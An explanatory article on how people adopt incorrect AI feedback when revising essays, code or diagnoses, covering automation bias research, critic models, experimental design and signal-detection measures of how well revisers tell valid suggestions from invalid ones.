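# Adopting incorrect AI feedback when revising work

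## What incorrect AI feedback is and how it gets into revised work

AI feedback is criticism that a computer system, now usually a language model, gives on a piece of work so that someone can improve it. It may be comments on an essay, a review of a program or a second opinion on a diagnosis. Some of it is wrong, and people sometimes make their work worse by acting on the wrong parts. Research on the problem comes from education, software engineering and medicine, and from AI laboratories that use models to criticise other models' output.

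### A correct function and a wrong correction

Suppose a student writes a Python function to add the whole numbers from 1 to n. Her loop runs over `range(1, n+1)`. Python's `range` excludes its second number, so for n = 5 the loop adds 1 through 5 and the function correctly returns 15. She asks an AI model to review the code. The model incorrectly flags the loop as running one step too far and suggests `range(1, n)` instead. The comment is specific, and it sounds plausible because beginners often make off-by-one errors. She accepts the change, so the loop now stops at 4 and the function returns 10.

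The student's case has a draft, a suggestion, a decision and a revised work. A suggestion is one item of feedback that a person, called the reviser, can accept or reject on its own. It is valid if its criticism is true and its change would improve this particular piece of work; otherwise it is invalid. Adoption means making the suggested change, so reading a comment or agreeing with it is not enough. The student made a harmful switch because she went from a right answer to a wrong one after AI advice.

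Three separate things may have gone wrong here: the student accepted a wrong suggestion, the program got worse, and she may now believe that `range` includes its last number, which would cause errors in her next program too. Studies often measure only one of these, and none guarantees the others. She could adopt an invalid suggestion that does no harm, such as a check for negative values in a program that never produces any. Or she could break the function, run it, see 10, put the old line back, and understand `range` better than before.

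Models do make this complaint, even though a single run would expose the mistake. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took more than 700 short programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy solution, and asked five language models whether the code met the stated requirement. They sorted 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct code. Of these, 553 (13.2%) alleged a boundary error like the one above. Almost half alleged a broader flaw in the logic, often without a counterexample that anyone could check, and 14.1% faulted the code for breaking a rule that wasn't in the task.

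How often a model rejected correct code depended a good deal on the wording of the prompt. When asked for only a yes or no, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises. When also asked for an explanation and a fix, it rejected 73.2%. This is a problem because revisers need an explanation and a fix. The rate rose much less for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 25.6% to 34.1%. Newer models have since replaced all five models tested, so these rates are weak evidence about the systems a school or company would buy today.

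### The ways feedback can be wrong

The summing function is enough to illustrate the main kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Example | Can the reviser adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious criticism | The loop is correct; the AI reports an off-by-one error | Yes |
| True criticism, wrong remedy | The draft has `range(1, n)` and drops the last number; the AI notices, but proposes `range(1, n+2)`, which gives 21 for n = 5 | Yes |
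| Invented support | The AI backs its change with a page of Python documentation that does not exist | Yes |
| Sound in general, wrong for this draft | The AI recommends the formula n(n+1)/2 in an exercise whose purpose is to practise loops | Yes |
| Missed fault | The draft has `range(1, n)`; the AI calls it correct | No, there is nothing to adopt |

Spurious criticism is feedback that reports a fault that does not exist. Jin and Chen call it a false negative because they count code that passes as a "positive", while medical researchers call it a false positive because they count a reported problem as a "positive". Anyone comparing error rates across fields has to check what "positive" means in each.

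AI feedback on prose can also be incorrect. In *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments*, Jia, Cui and colleagues had two systems comment on 50 student project reports. Hallucinated content made up 27.1% of the output from a small model they had trained on instructors' comments and 23.5% of the output from a GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. Some of it contradicted the report, such as a comment that the test plan is missing when the report includes one. A student can refute that by pointing to the plan. Other claims were neither supported nor contradicted by the report. These are probably harder to dismiss, although anyone who had written the report would recognize the error in the paper's own example, a comment about small text in screenshots on a report without any images.

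A reviser who confirms that the AI's criticism is true may still adopt a wrong fix, because the fix needs its own check. For code, Jin and Chen suggest running both the original program and the model's fix against tests and using the results to choose between them, but there is no equivalent for essays.

Invented support and ill-fitting advice are easiest to see in an experiment reported in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions on each draft, four of them deliberately flawed. One offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Another recommended a data source irrelevant to the student's question. A third explained how to interpret possible results, which is reasonable in a proposal, but the interpretation was illogical. The last recommended moving the hypothesis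 after a long background passage, a structure that suits some kinds of writing but not a proposal. Three of the four look like good advice unless the student checks them against the draft.

Tao also checked a sample of the suggestions that were supposed to be sound (76, by the study's design). Five were flawed: three overstated a theoretical claim, one proposed an analysis that did not fit, and one named a writing problem that the draft did not have. Jia and colleagues reported far higher rates for older systems and another task, so AI feedback probably has no single error rate. Tao's result also rests on one reader's judgement of a small sample.

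When AI feedback misses a fault, it misleads the student only by omission. In hand-coded feedback from a programming course, *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) lists 12 cases in which the model reported an error that did not exist, 7 in which it found nothing wrong although the code was failing its tests, and 4 more in which it named a wrong issue and missed the real one. These counts are too small to give rates. But the last kind of error matters because it gives the student a wrong correction to adopt and, once they have adopted it, a reason to stop looking for the real issue.

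### Automation bias and overreliance

People followed wrong advice from machines long before language models existed. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough independent checking, even against contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts that aviation researchers first described it. Others later found it among doctors using decision software. In discussing hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

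Relying on incorrect AI feedback produces two classic errors. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a student changes her correct loop to use `range(1, n)` because the AI told her to. An error of omission is missing a problem because the AI did not flag it, as when she writes the incorrect `range(1, n)` herself, receives a clean review and hands the program in.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both omission and commission errors. They gave 120 senior medical students nine simulated patients and a list of drugs to prescribe for each, with one dangerous drug on every list. In some cases the software gave no alerts, in some it flagged the dangerous drug, and in some it failed to flag the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. Students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases without alerts, 8.3% with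 correct alerts and 77.8% with incorrect alerts. Commission errors, which here meant leaving out a safe drug, rose from 7.4% without alerts to 64.3% when the software warned against it. Students made these errors even though they had a drug reference one click away and had been told to double-check against it.

The omission figure needs some caution because every incorrect case paired the omission with a false alarm. A student who has just dealt with a false alarm may feel that she has found the problem, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the omission itself. It also involved students rather than practising doctors, and no real patients. Still, the same pairing appeared in the programming course, and it would not be surprising for a review to include one confident false comment and miss the real fault.

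Overreliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong. The literature does not consistently distinguish it from automation bias. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) define the bias as the tendency to over-rely on automation. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines a passage of the European Union's AI Act that uses the term for a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) instead lists automation bias among the mechanisms that researchers have proposed to explain overreliance. This last usage is more helpful for anyone running a test because it separates overreliance, which can be counted, from one of its possible causes.

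Researchers also have to choose which cases to count. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, follows a proposal from Goddard's review to look only at "negative consultations", cases in which someone was right at first and then adopted the system's incorrect output. Counting only these harmful switches leaves out people who would have been wrong anyway.

Revisers can adopt a lot of incorrect AI feedback without being foolish. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who has good reason to think her AI system is more accurate than the average cardiologist. The system gives a 76% likelihood of one condition, and she treats for it, but the patient has another. By definition, she over-relied on the system in that case. Yet it is sensible to have a policy of following a better-informed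 adviser, and Holm and colleagues argue that people in her position are mostly not negligent. A way to distinguish this piece of advice from the system's usual advice would have helped her.

### Why AI laboratories care

Laboratories have their own reason to study bad criticism, because they train models partly on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rated well. This method fails when the raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, which becomes more likely as models take on work that even experts struggle to check. One proposed remedy is a critic model, a language model trained or prompted to criticise a piece of work so that a human evaluator notices problems she would otherwise have missed. But McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *LLM Critics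 Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the report on OpenAI's CriticGPT, that a critic's hallucinated bugs could mislead people into mistakes they might have avoided.

One way to test a critique is to have someone revise the work with it and see whether the work improves, since that is what the critique is for. But the score depends on the reviser as well as the critic. If a critique of a program reports one real bug and one imaginary one, a reviser who accepts both repairs one line and breaks another, while a reviser who can tell them apart ends up with a better program. With a very capable reviser, the critic's false alarms may not affect the score at all. The test is therefore fair to the critic only if the reviser is able to reject bad criticism.

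Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, show what happens with no rejection whatever. They took 20 competition problems with 40 submitted programs each, asked a model to find and fix bugs, applied whatever it proposed, and fed the result back in, over and over. Two probabilities describe each round:

- the repair rate α, the chance that an incorrect program becomes correct;
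- the damage rate β, the chance that a correct program becomes incorrect.

If each round fixes a share α of the incorrect programs and breaks a share β of the correct ones, the share of correct programs, p, changes by α(1 − p) − βp. Accepting everything therefore helps only while p is below α/(α + β). When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fixed one bug at a time with its randomness switched off, α was 0.023 in runs that began with incorrect programs and β was 0.293 in runs that began with correct ones, so accepting everything would help only if fewer than about 7% of the programs were correct beforehand. When the model rewrote the whole file each time, the rates were 0.101 and 0.165, which raised that threshold to about 38%. In some runs, the model kept adding and removing the same change, in certain cases switching the program between correct and incorrect indefinitely.

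Both models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, are small, and neither had access to test results or its own earlier edits. The rates are averages over long runs, so the break-even calculations are approximate. A stronger critic would do better, but the same inequality would apply, so the better the draft is, the more the outcome depends on someone rejecting suggestions.

### Drafts, decisions and AI-written text

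The evidence on wrong AI output comes from three situations that differ in ways that matter.

In Tao's experiment, students received feedback on their own drafts, so they knew what they had meant to say and could compare each suggestion with what they had written. The researcher has a harder task, because someone qualified has to judge whether the revised essays are worse. Counting accepted suggestions is much easier, but it doesn't show that the work suffered.

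Harmful changes are easier to count when a system advises on a decision than when it comments on a draft. A doctor forms a judgement, sees the system's answer, and keeps or changes her own. There is usually one right answer, whereas a draft may have twenty places where a change might help or hurt. In decisions, the system may well also have more knowledge than the person it advises, as in the emergency department that Holm and colleagues describe. Prescribing alerts fall between the two, since they comment on an order that the doctor has just entered.

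In the remaining situation, the AI writes the text or code itself. The person has no earlier version that the AI could make worse, so the question is whether she catches faults in something she did not write. The AI can also influence her opinions. Tao and colleagues cite work by Jakesch and others in which people who wrote with an opinionated model shifted their stated views towards the model's. This effect is quite different from accepting a false criticism.

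Ordinary work mixes all of these. Of the 129 students in Tao's main comparison, 59 said they had already used AI while drafting, most of them to improve the writing, so some of the feedback they judged was an AI's criticism of AI-assisted prose. After the students chose their suggestions, the model rewrote the draft.

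## Testing whether revisers can tell valid feedback from invalid

To test a reviser, researchers plant errors in the feedback and see whether she rejects them. This differs from testing a critic model, where they plant errors in the work and see whether the critic finds them, as OpenAI did with the programs it gave CriticGPT. It is easy to misapply results from one test to the other. A critic that catches every planted bug may also report bugs that don't exist, and only a test with faulty feedback will show whether revisers reject those reports.

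Suppose a teacher wants to know whether her students can safely use an AI essay tool. Each student writes a draft and receives 20 suggestions, 15 valid and 5 invalid.

### Record the first version

The teacher should save each draft before any feedback appears, or she won't know whether a bad passage came from the tool or from the student. For the same reason, tests of judgement should record a person's answer before showing the AI's advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out that a person whose final answer matches the AI's may have followed the advice or already held that view. They therefore had participants answer both before and after seeing the advice.

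Asking people to answer before they see the AI's output changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may stick to an answer they have already given, and that earlier research found less overreliance among people who answered first. So this kind of test may make a tool look safer than it will be in a workplace where the AI's output appears straight away. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses an experiment on predicting re-arrest. It found that people who answered first followed the AI at closer to the best overall rate, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

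This matters less for essays and programs, because the writer already has a draft. When real users never give a first answer, researchers can have a separate group do the task without AI and use that group's answers to estimate what the users would have said, though this is also an approximation.

### Fix which suggestions are valid

The teacher can plant flaws in the feedback, or she can collect the tool's ordinary output and have experts judge it. If she plants the flaws, she knows the right decision on each suggestion in advance. A language model can write the flawed suggestions. Tao and colleagues checked a tenth of the feedback they had generated, and every flawed suggestion in that sample had the flaw they had asked for. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than the tool's natural mistakes, so it is best to base them on errors the tool has actually made.

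Having experts judge real AI suggestions keeps the AI's natural mistakes in the test but adds the experts' own. At least two people should judge each suggestion separately, and the report should give their agreement beyond chance, because raw agreement overstates how reliable the judgements are. If two coders each mark 75% of suggestions as valid at random, they will still agree on about 62.5% of them. An observed agreement of 80% is therefore a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.47).

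Some disagreements will be about taste, and the teacher shouldn't count these as errors. A student who rejects a reasonable suggestion to lengthen her introduction may want a short one. Tao and colleagues analysed students' written reasons only for the flawed suggestions, because the worth of a sound suggestion depends on the writer's goals. For the same reason, students revising prose shouldn't be expected to accept every valid suggestion. Suggestions that the coders can't agree on belong in a separate category.

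The teacher must also decide how many suggestions will be wrong. Half were wrong in both Tao's and Schemmer's experiments, although the model behind the advice in Schemmer's was 86% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, which was the task. Equal numbers of valid and invalid suggestions give the most precise comparison for a given amount of work, but they are unrealistic. People who find a mistake in every other suggestion may become warier than they would be with the real tool. At a realistic rate, such as one in twenty, each student would see a single invalid suggestion and the teacher would need a very large class. A reasonable compromise is to give most students extra invalid suggestions and a smaller group the realistic mix, then check whether both groups accept invalid suggestions about as often.

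### Present the suggestions as the real tool does

If the real tool returns a list of suggestions and offers to apply them all, the test should do the same. Tao and colleagues showed students all eight suggestions at once, with the usual small notice that AI content can include mistakes. Instructors introduced the exercise as preparation for a class discussion and did not prompt students to look for flaws. Telling students that some of the comments are wrong turns the exercise into a search for errors, so they will probably show better judgement than they normally would.

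Anyone who conceals the purpose of the test has a duty to explain it afterwards. Otherwise some students will leave believing an invented theory. The same concern rules out tests on real patients in a hospital.

The order of suggestions should vary from student to student. Tao's students all saw the same sequence, with the sound suggestions in first, second, fifth and seventh place, so the flawed ones came later on average. Fatigue or growing suspicion could therefore have affected the comparison between sound and flawed suggestions. The order would not explain a difference between groups of students, since every group saw the same sequence.

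### Log each decision

For every suggestion, the log should record whether the student accepted it, rejected it or used it in altered form, how long she took, and the text before and after. A trial run is worthwhile because it can catch configuration errors. In one of Tao's three groups, such an error meant that students who chose to accept "some" suggestions could select only one, and the researchers had to give up analysing that group's individual choices.

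Asking people how much they rely on the AI is a poor substitute for measuring how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with that measure (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of its variation.

Logging is harder when the tool has no accept button and people work its ideas into their own sentences, so some researchers measure how closely the final text resembles the suggestion. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story, with an AI suggestion for one task and without one for the other. Texts by people who had seen the suggestion scored 0.676 for similarity in meaning to it. Texts by people who had not seen it still scored 0.642, because any two answers about the same story have a lot in common. Without that baseline,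 0.676 would have looked like wholesale adoption. The researchers had also checked that every suggestion was accurate, so even a large difference would have been evidence of adoption, not overreliance.

### Score the revised work blind

To find out whether the essays got worse, the teacher needs scorers who don't know which version is the revision or which students received feedback. She should not score the essays herself, because she knows where the planted flaws are and would notice them more easily than an ordinary reader.

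Scorers should rate each changed passage as well as the whole essay, because a single grade can easily fail to reflect one false citation among nine improved sentences. Researchers can also use the passage scores to calculate the average gain from a valid change and the average loss from an invalid one. For programs, tests that the reviser has not seen can replace much of this scoring.

### Include a group without feedback

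People improve their work on a second look, with or without AI. The largest demonstration is *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), which randomly selected about half of the reviews submitted to a large AI conference and had a system of language models comment on them. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% changed their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those who received none, not counting very small edits such as typo corrections. Without the comparison group, the researchers would have attributed all the changes to the AI.

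The comparison has to keep everyone in their randomly assigned group. In the same study, reviewers who updated their reviews after receiving comments added about 80 words, while those who received comments but did not update added about 2. But people who choose to revise differ from those who do not; for example, reviewers who submitted early revised more. When Thakkar and colleagues compared all the reviews selected for feedback with all those not selected, selection added only about 14 words. That figure is diluted because some selected reviews got no comments, but it avoids the self-selection.

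Students assigned to receive no feedback may get it from a tool other than their teacher's. Welzel and Vincent excluded 7 of their 54 participants for using outside tools. If the class is big enough, another group should receive only the valid suggestions. Comparing that group with the one that receives mixed feedback gives the most direct estimate of how much harm the invalid suggestions do.

### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

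Suppose students accept 80% of the valid suggestions and 60% of the invalid ones. The gap of 20 percentage points depends both on how well they can tell the two apart and on how readily they accept suggestions in general. It shrinks when they accept nearly everything, even if their judgement has not changed. A small gap could therefore come from poor judgement or from accepting suggestions too readily, and these problems call for different remedies.

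Signal detection theory, a standard model of judgement under uncertainty, separates them. Imagine that each suggestion makes some impression of soundness on the reviser. Valid suggestions make a stronger impression on average, but there is a lot of overlap, and she accepts whatever comes above her personal threshold. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average impressions that valid and invalid suggestions make, in units of their spread. The criterion c is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Nobody can observe the impressions, but the valid acceptance rate a_v and the invalid acceptance rate a_i are enough to recover both numbers:

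d′ = z(a_v) − z(a_i)

c = −½ [z(a_v) + z(a_i)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a percentage p of the area under the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Any spreadsheet can calculate z.

For the teacher's class, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(60%) is 0.25, so d′ is about 0.59. A student with that score, shown one valid and one invalid suggestion side by side, would pick the valid one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The criterion c is −0.55, where negative values mean a general readiness to accept suggestions and positive values mean caution. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas and interprets c the same way to study when language models choose to act. Students who accepted 97% of valid suggestions and 90% of invalid ones would have the same d′, although the two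 rates differ by only 7 points.

Tao's students who simply accepted or rejected each suggestion accepted 81% of the correct ones and 65% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.49 and a c of about −0.63. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people made a judgement with AI advice, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and incorrect advice 20% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. The students accepted advice much more readily than the people in the pooled datasets, but the two groups were about equally bad at telling good advice from bad. The comparison is rough, because Tao counted every suggestion and Berger only disagreements, and the tasks have little in common. Still, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues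 (2025) describe the same difficulty as common in empirical studies, where people follow AI too much or too little, which suggests that they cannot distinguish correct advice from wrong.

With few suggestions per person, d′ is very unstable. A student who accepts 12 of 15 valid suggestions and 3 of 5 invalid ones scores 0.59. Rejecting one more invalid suggestion would raise her score to 1.09, and accepting one more would lower it to 0. The teacher can use a test this short to describe the class but not to grade a student.

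d′ cannot be calculated for people who accept everything, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, for valid and invalid suggestions separately. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it in a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates. The correction works when there are equal numbers of valid and invalid suggestions. With 15 valid and 5 invalid, a student who accepted all 20 has corrected rates of 96.9% and 91.7%, which give her a d′ of 0.48 although she did not discriminate between them. This could badly distort a class average when many students accept everything, as 20 of the 65 in Tao's accept-or-reject group did.

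A safer approach is to analyse all the decisions together with a statistical model that gives each student and each suggestion its own baseline. Tao and colleagues did this for 1,032 decisions by 129 students. Treating the decisions as independent would have overstated the precision of the results, since one student's eight decisions are likely to resemble one another.

### When accepting feedback pays

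Whether feedback improves the work also depends on how much of it is valid and on what each change is worth. Take one suggestion. With probability v it is valid. The reviser then accepts it with probability a_v and gains g. With probability 1 − v it is invalid, and she then accepts it with probability a_i and loses h. A rejected suggestion changes nothing. The average effect per suggestion is therefore

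v · a_v · g − (1 − v) · a_i · h

Suppose a valid change improves an essay by one point and an invalid change worsens it by three, perhaps because a false citation damages a paper more than a clearer sentence helps it. If students adopt 80% of valid suggestions and 60% of invalid ones, then with 15 valid and 5 invalid suggestions, the average essay gains 15 × 0.8 × 1 = 12 points and loses 5 × 0.6 × 3 = 9, for a net gain of 3. If the tool gets worse and gives 12 valid and 8 invalid suggestions, the same judgement produces a gain of 9.6 and a loss of 14.4, so the average essay ends up 4.8 points worse.

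Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even share of valid suggestions:

v = a_i · h / (a_v · g + a_i · h)

The break-even share for this class is 1.8/2.6, or about 0.69. Below that share, the students would do better to ignore the tool. The formula assumes that the effects of separate suggestions add up, and it leaves out the time spent reading them and anything the students learn, correctly or incorrectly.

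If the students become more careful only by accepting fewer suggestions, without judging them any better, their d′ stays at 0.59. Lowering acceptance of valid suggestions to 60% then lowers acceptance of invalid ones to about 37%. The table compares this with other ways of handling the original 15 and 5.

| Reviser | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Net effect if h = 1 | Net effect if h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
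| Original class (d′ = 0.59) | 80% | 60% | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| More cautious, same judgement (d′ = 0.59) | 60% | 37% | +7.2 | +3.5 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | +10.0 | 0 |
| Better judgement (d′ = 1.5) | 80% | 26% | +10.7 | +8.2 |

General caution helps slightly when invalid changes do a lot of harm, but makes results somewhat worse when they do little. If h is 1, a student who accepts every suggestion unread does better than the original class, because three quarters of the suggestions are valid and the class rejects a fifth of those. Better judgement improves results in both columns, and helps much more than caution does when invalid changes do a lot of harm.

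Under this model, every situation has a best level of readiness. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that this level depends on how common real signals are, on d′, and on the ratio of costs to benefits. In the notation used here, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of (1 − v)h/(vg), divided by d′. With 15 valid suggestions, 5 invalid ones and h = 3, this is 0. The cautious students are almost there already, so adjusting further would gain them almost nothing. With h = 1 it is about −1.9, which means accepting almost everything. When rejecting a suggestion has its own downside, such as the time a doctor spends documenting why she overrode a warning, the calculation needs a value for each of the four outcomes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the model in that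 form.

Berger's data are a real case of people being too cautious about AI advice. When the AI and the person disagreed, the AI was right about 62% of the time, and losing a right answer counted as much as gaining one. At the acceptance rates above, people gained a net of about 13 correct answers per 100 disagreements. They would have gained about 24 if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were poor at telling good advice from bad and also relied on the advice too little. A campaign against overreliance would have made these people less accurate on average. It might still be justified where a mistake the AI introduces is much worse than one it fails to prevent.

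### Measures that use a first answer

Studies of decisions often report two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. Both use only the cases in which the advice could have changed whether the answer was right:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)**: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she ended up right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)**: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she stayed right.

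RAIR is thus a valid acceptance rate and 1 − RSR is an invalid acceptance rate, both calculated only from cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 cases, once before seeing an AI's answer and once after.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 60 | 15 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 20 | 5 |

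The doctor switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where it could correct her and in 6 of the 15 where it could mislead her. Her RAIR and RSR are both 60%, which gives a d′ of about 0.51. If the researcher had not recorded her first answers, he would have known only that her final answer matched the AI's in 72 of the 80 cases where the AI was right and 11 of the 20 where it was wrong, and he would have calculated a d′ of 1.16. Most of the difference comes from cases where she and the AI agreed from the start.

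The 6 harmful switches are 40% of the cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong, 8% of the cases in which she was right, and 6% of all her cases. The 40% figure (1 − RSR) measures how well she resists bad advice, while the 6% figure measures the harm a hospital should expect if its cases and its AI resemble those in the test. Because all three rates are legitimate, reporting "the rate of harmful switches" without the denominator is close to useless.

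RAIR and RSR have to be read together. In Schemmer and colleagues' group that saw advice without explanations, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%. This means people switched in about 30% of the cases where the AI was right and 28% of the cases where it was wrong, so d′ was about 0.04. Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, but people mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong. Those first answers were slightly better than the advice (55.5% correct against 50%), so nearly random switching lowered their accuracy to 53.9%. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised RAIR relative to explanations that highlighted features, but lowered RSR relative to no explanation. This pattern would appear if examples made people more willing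 to accept advice in general.

Other studies, including *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), have adopted the two definitions, but the terminology is not settled. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, shows that switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is called "appropriate reliance" under one scheme, "correct AI reliance" under another and "beneficial over-reliance" under a third. The review also finds limited research on whether the measures are valid across domains. Publishing the raw counts therefore helps, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

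### How an average improvement can hide harm

The imaginary doctor went from 75 correct answers to 81 with the AI because 12 patients gained a correct diagnosis and 6 others lost one that their doctor had already made. The AI may be a success on balance, but a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would miss those 6 losses.

The same thing happened in the data that Berger and colleagues pooled. From their estimates, AI advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so average accuracy rose. With a less accurate AI or unusually difficult cases, the same behaviour could have lowered it.

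An average can also rise because people have become more willing to follow advice, even if they are no better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But the study found no measurable difference between explanations' effects on following correct advice and on following incorrect advice, and it warns against treating the increase as evidence that people got better at telling the two apart. Studies that report an overall improvement should therefore also report results separately for valid and invalid feedback.

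### Objections from decision theory

All the measures so far judge a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. Guo and colleagues argue that this is the wrong standard because the person cannot know the outcome when she decides. If the AI is right 90% of the time on similar cases and she is right 60% of the time, she should follow it, and that decision is correct even when the AI turns out to be wrong. The junior doctor in Holm's example was in this position. Guo and colleagues credit Fok and Weld with distinguishing "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the advice proved correct, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better.

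They also object that simple measures count every error equally. Accepting wrong advice matters little if the person's own answer was almost as likely to be wrong, but it matters a lot if she had very good grounds for her answer. The usual definitions can also lead to contradictory conclusions. When people with AI help do worse than the AI alone, researchers may conclude that these people rely on the AI too little, yet the same data may show that most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice.

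Their alternative uses two reference points. The baseline is the better of two policies, always following the AI or always following the person. The benchmark is the score of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's, and chooses between the answers as well as that information allows. They then divide a real person's shortfall from the benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

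The doctor's 100 cases illustrate the calculation. Following the AI every time would give 80 correct answers, which is the baseline. A perfect chooser would get 95, which is the benchmark, because both answers are wrong in only 5 cases. The doctor switched to the AI's answer in 18 of her 35 disagreements with it, and got 81. A perfect chooser limited to 18 switches would have made 18 of the 20 helpful ones and got 93. So of the 15 points between the baseline and the benchmark, the doctor lost 2 by switching too rarely and 12 by switching in the wrong cases. Telling her to trust the AI more, or less, would address how often she switches, which accounts for the smaller loss.

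Guo and colleagues found much the same when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others on law-school admission questions. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from people misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. The original researchers had suspected that explanations led people to rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little.

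This result depends partly on how demanding the benchmark is. When every case is unique, as texts usually are, the main version of the calculation in effect assumes that the rational decision-maker knows the answer, as the perfect chooser above does. No real person could match that, so this version exaggerates discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a less demanding benchmark that groups similar cases together and report that their conclusions held.

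The method requires a first answer, a score for every outcome and a choice between two answers, so it suits diagnoses much better than essays. The objection about outcomes is also weaker for feedback on a draft, because a student who can check a comment against her own report doesn't need to estimate how often the AI is right. If she accepts a false comment anyway, it is fair to call that an error. The objection is much stronger when the reviser has no practical way to check, as in the emergency department.

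Even without calculating the losses, a reader can use the reference points to check whether a test could have detected good judgement at all. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so consistently better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained almost nothing from considering their answers. Participants in such a test can do little better than follow the AI every time, so the results give almost no evidence of whether they could recognise a mistake.

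## What happens when students receive incorrect feedback

Findings from classroom studies seem to differ on how readily students accept wrong feedback. Eighth-graders in one study acted on nearly every false criticism they received, while undergraduates in another disputed or ignored more than a third of ChatGPT's feedback.

### False criticisms and false ticks in science essays

*Potential Pitfalls of False Positives* (Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues, 2024) studied eighth-grade science classes in the American Midwest. The students ran a virtual roller coaster and wrote an essay explaining how height, mass and energy affect the ride. A program called PyrEval checked each essay for six key ideas and returned a chart with a green tick beside each idea it found and an orange question mark beside each one it didn't. The chart also showed the program's confidence in each result. The students knew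 that the feedback came from AI and might be wrong. They revised their essays and resubmitted them to PyrEval.

The researchers picked 60 students at random and compared PyrEval's verdicts on their first drafts with human coding. Of 360 verdicts, 91 were wrong. Sixty-seven were missed faults (labelled "false positives" in the study), where PyrEval marked an idea as present when it was not in the essay. The other 24 were spurious criticisms ("false negatives"), where the idea was in the essay but the chart showed it as missing. Students acted on 22 of the 24 spurious criticisms but only 15 of the 67 missed faults. The reported odds of acting on a missed fault were 99% lower than for a spurious criticism, but the paper's odds ratio of 0.026 means they were about 97% lower.

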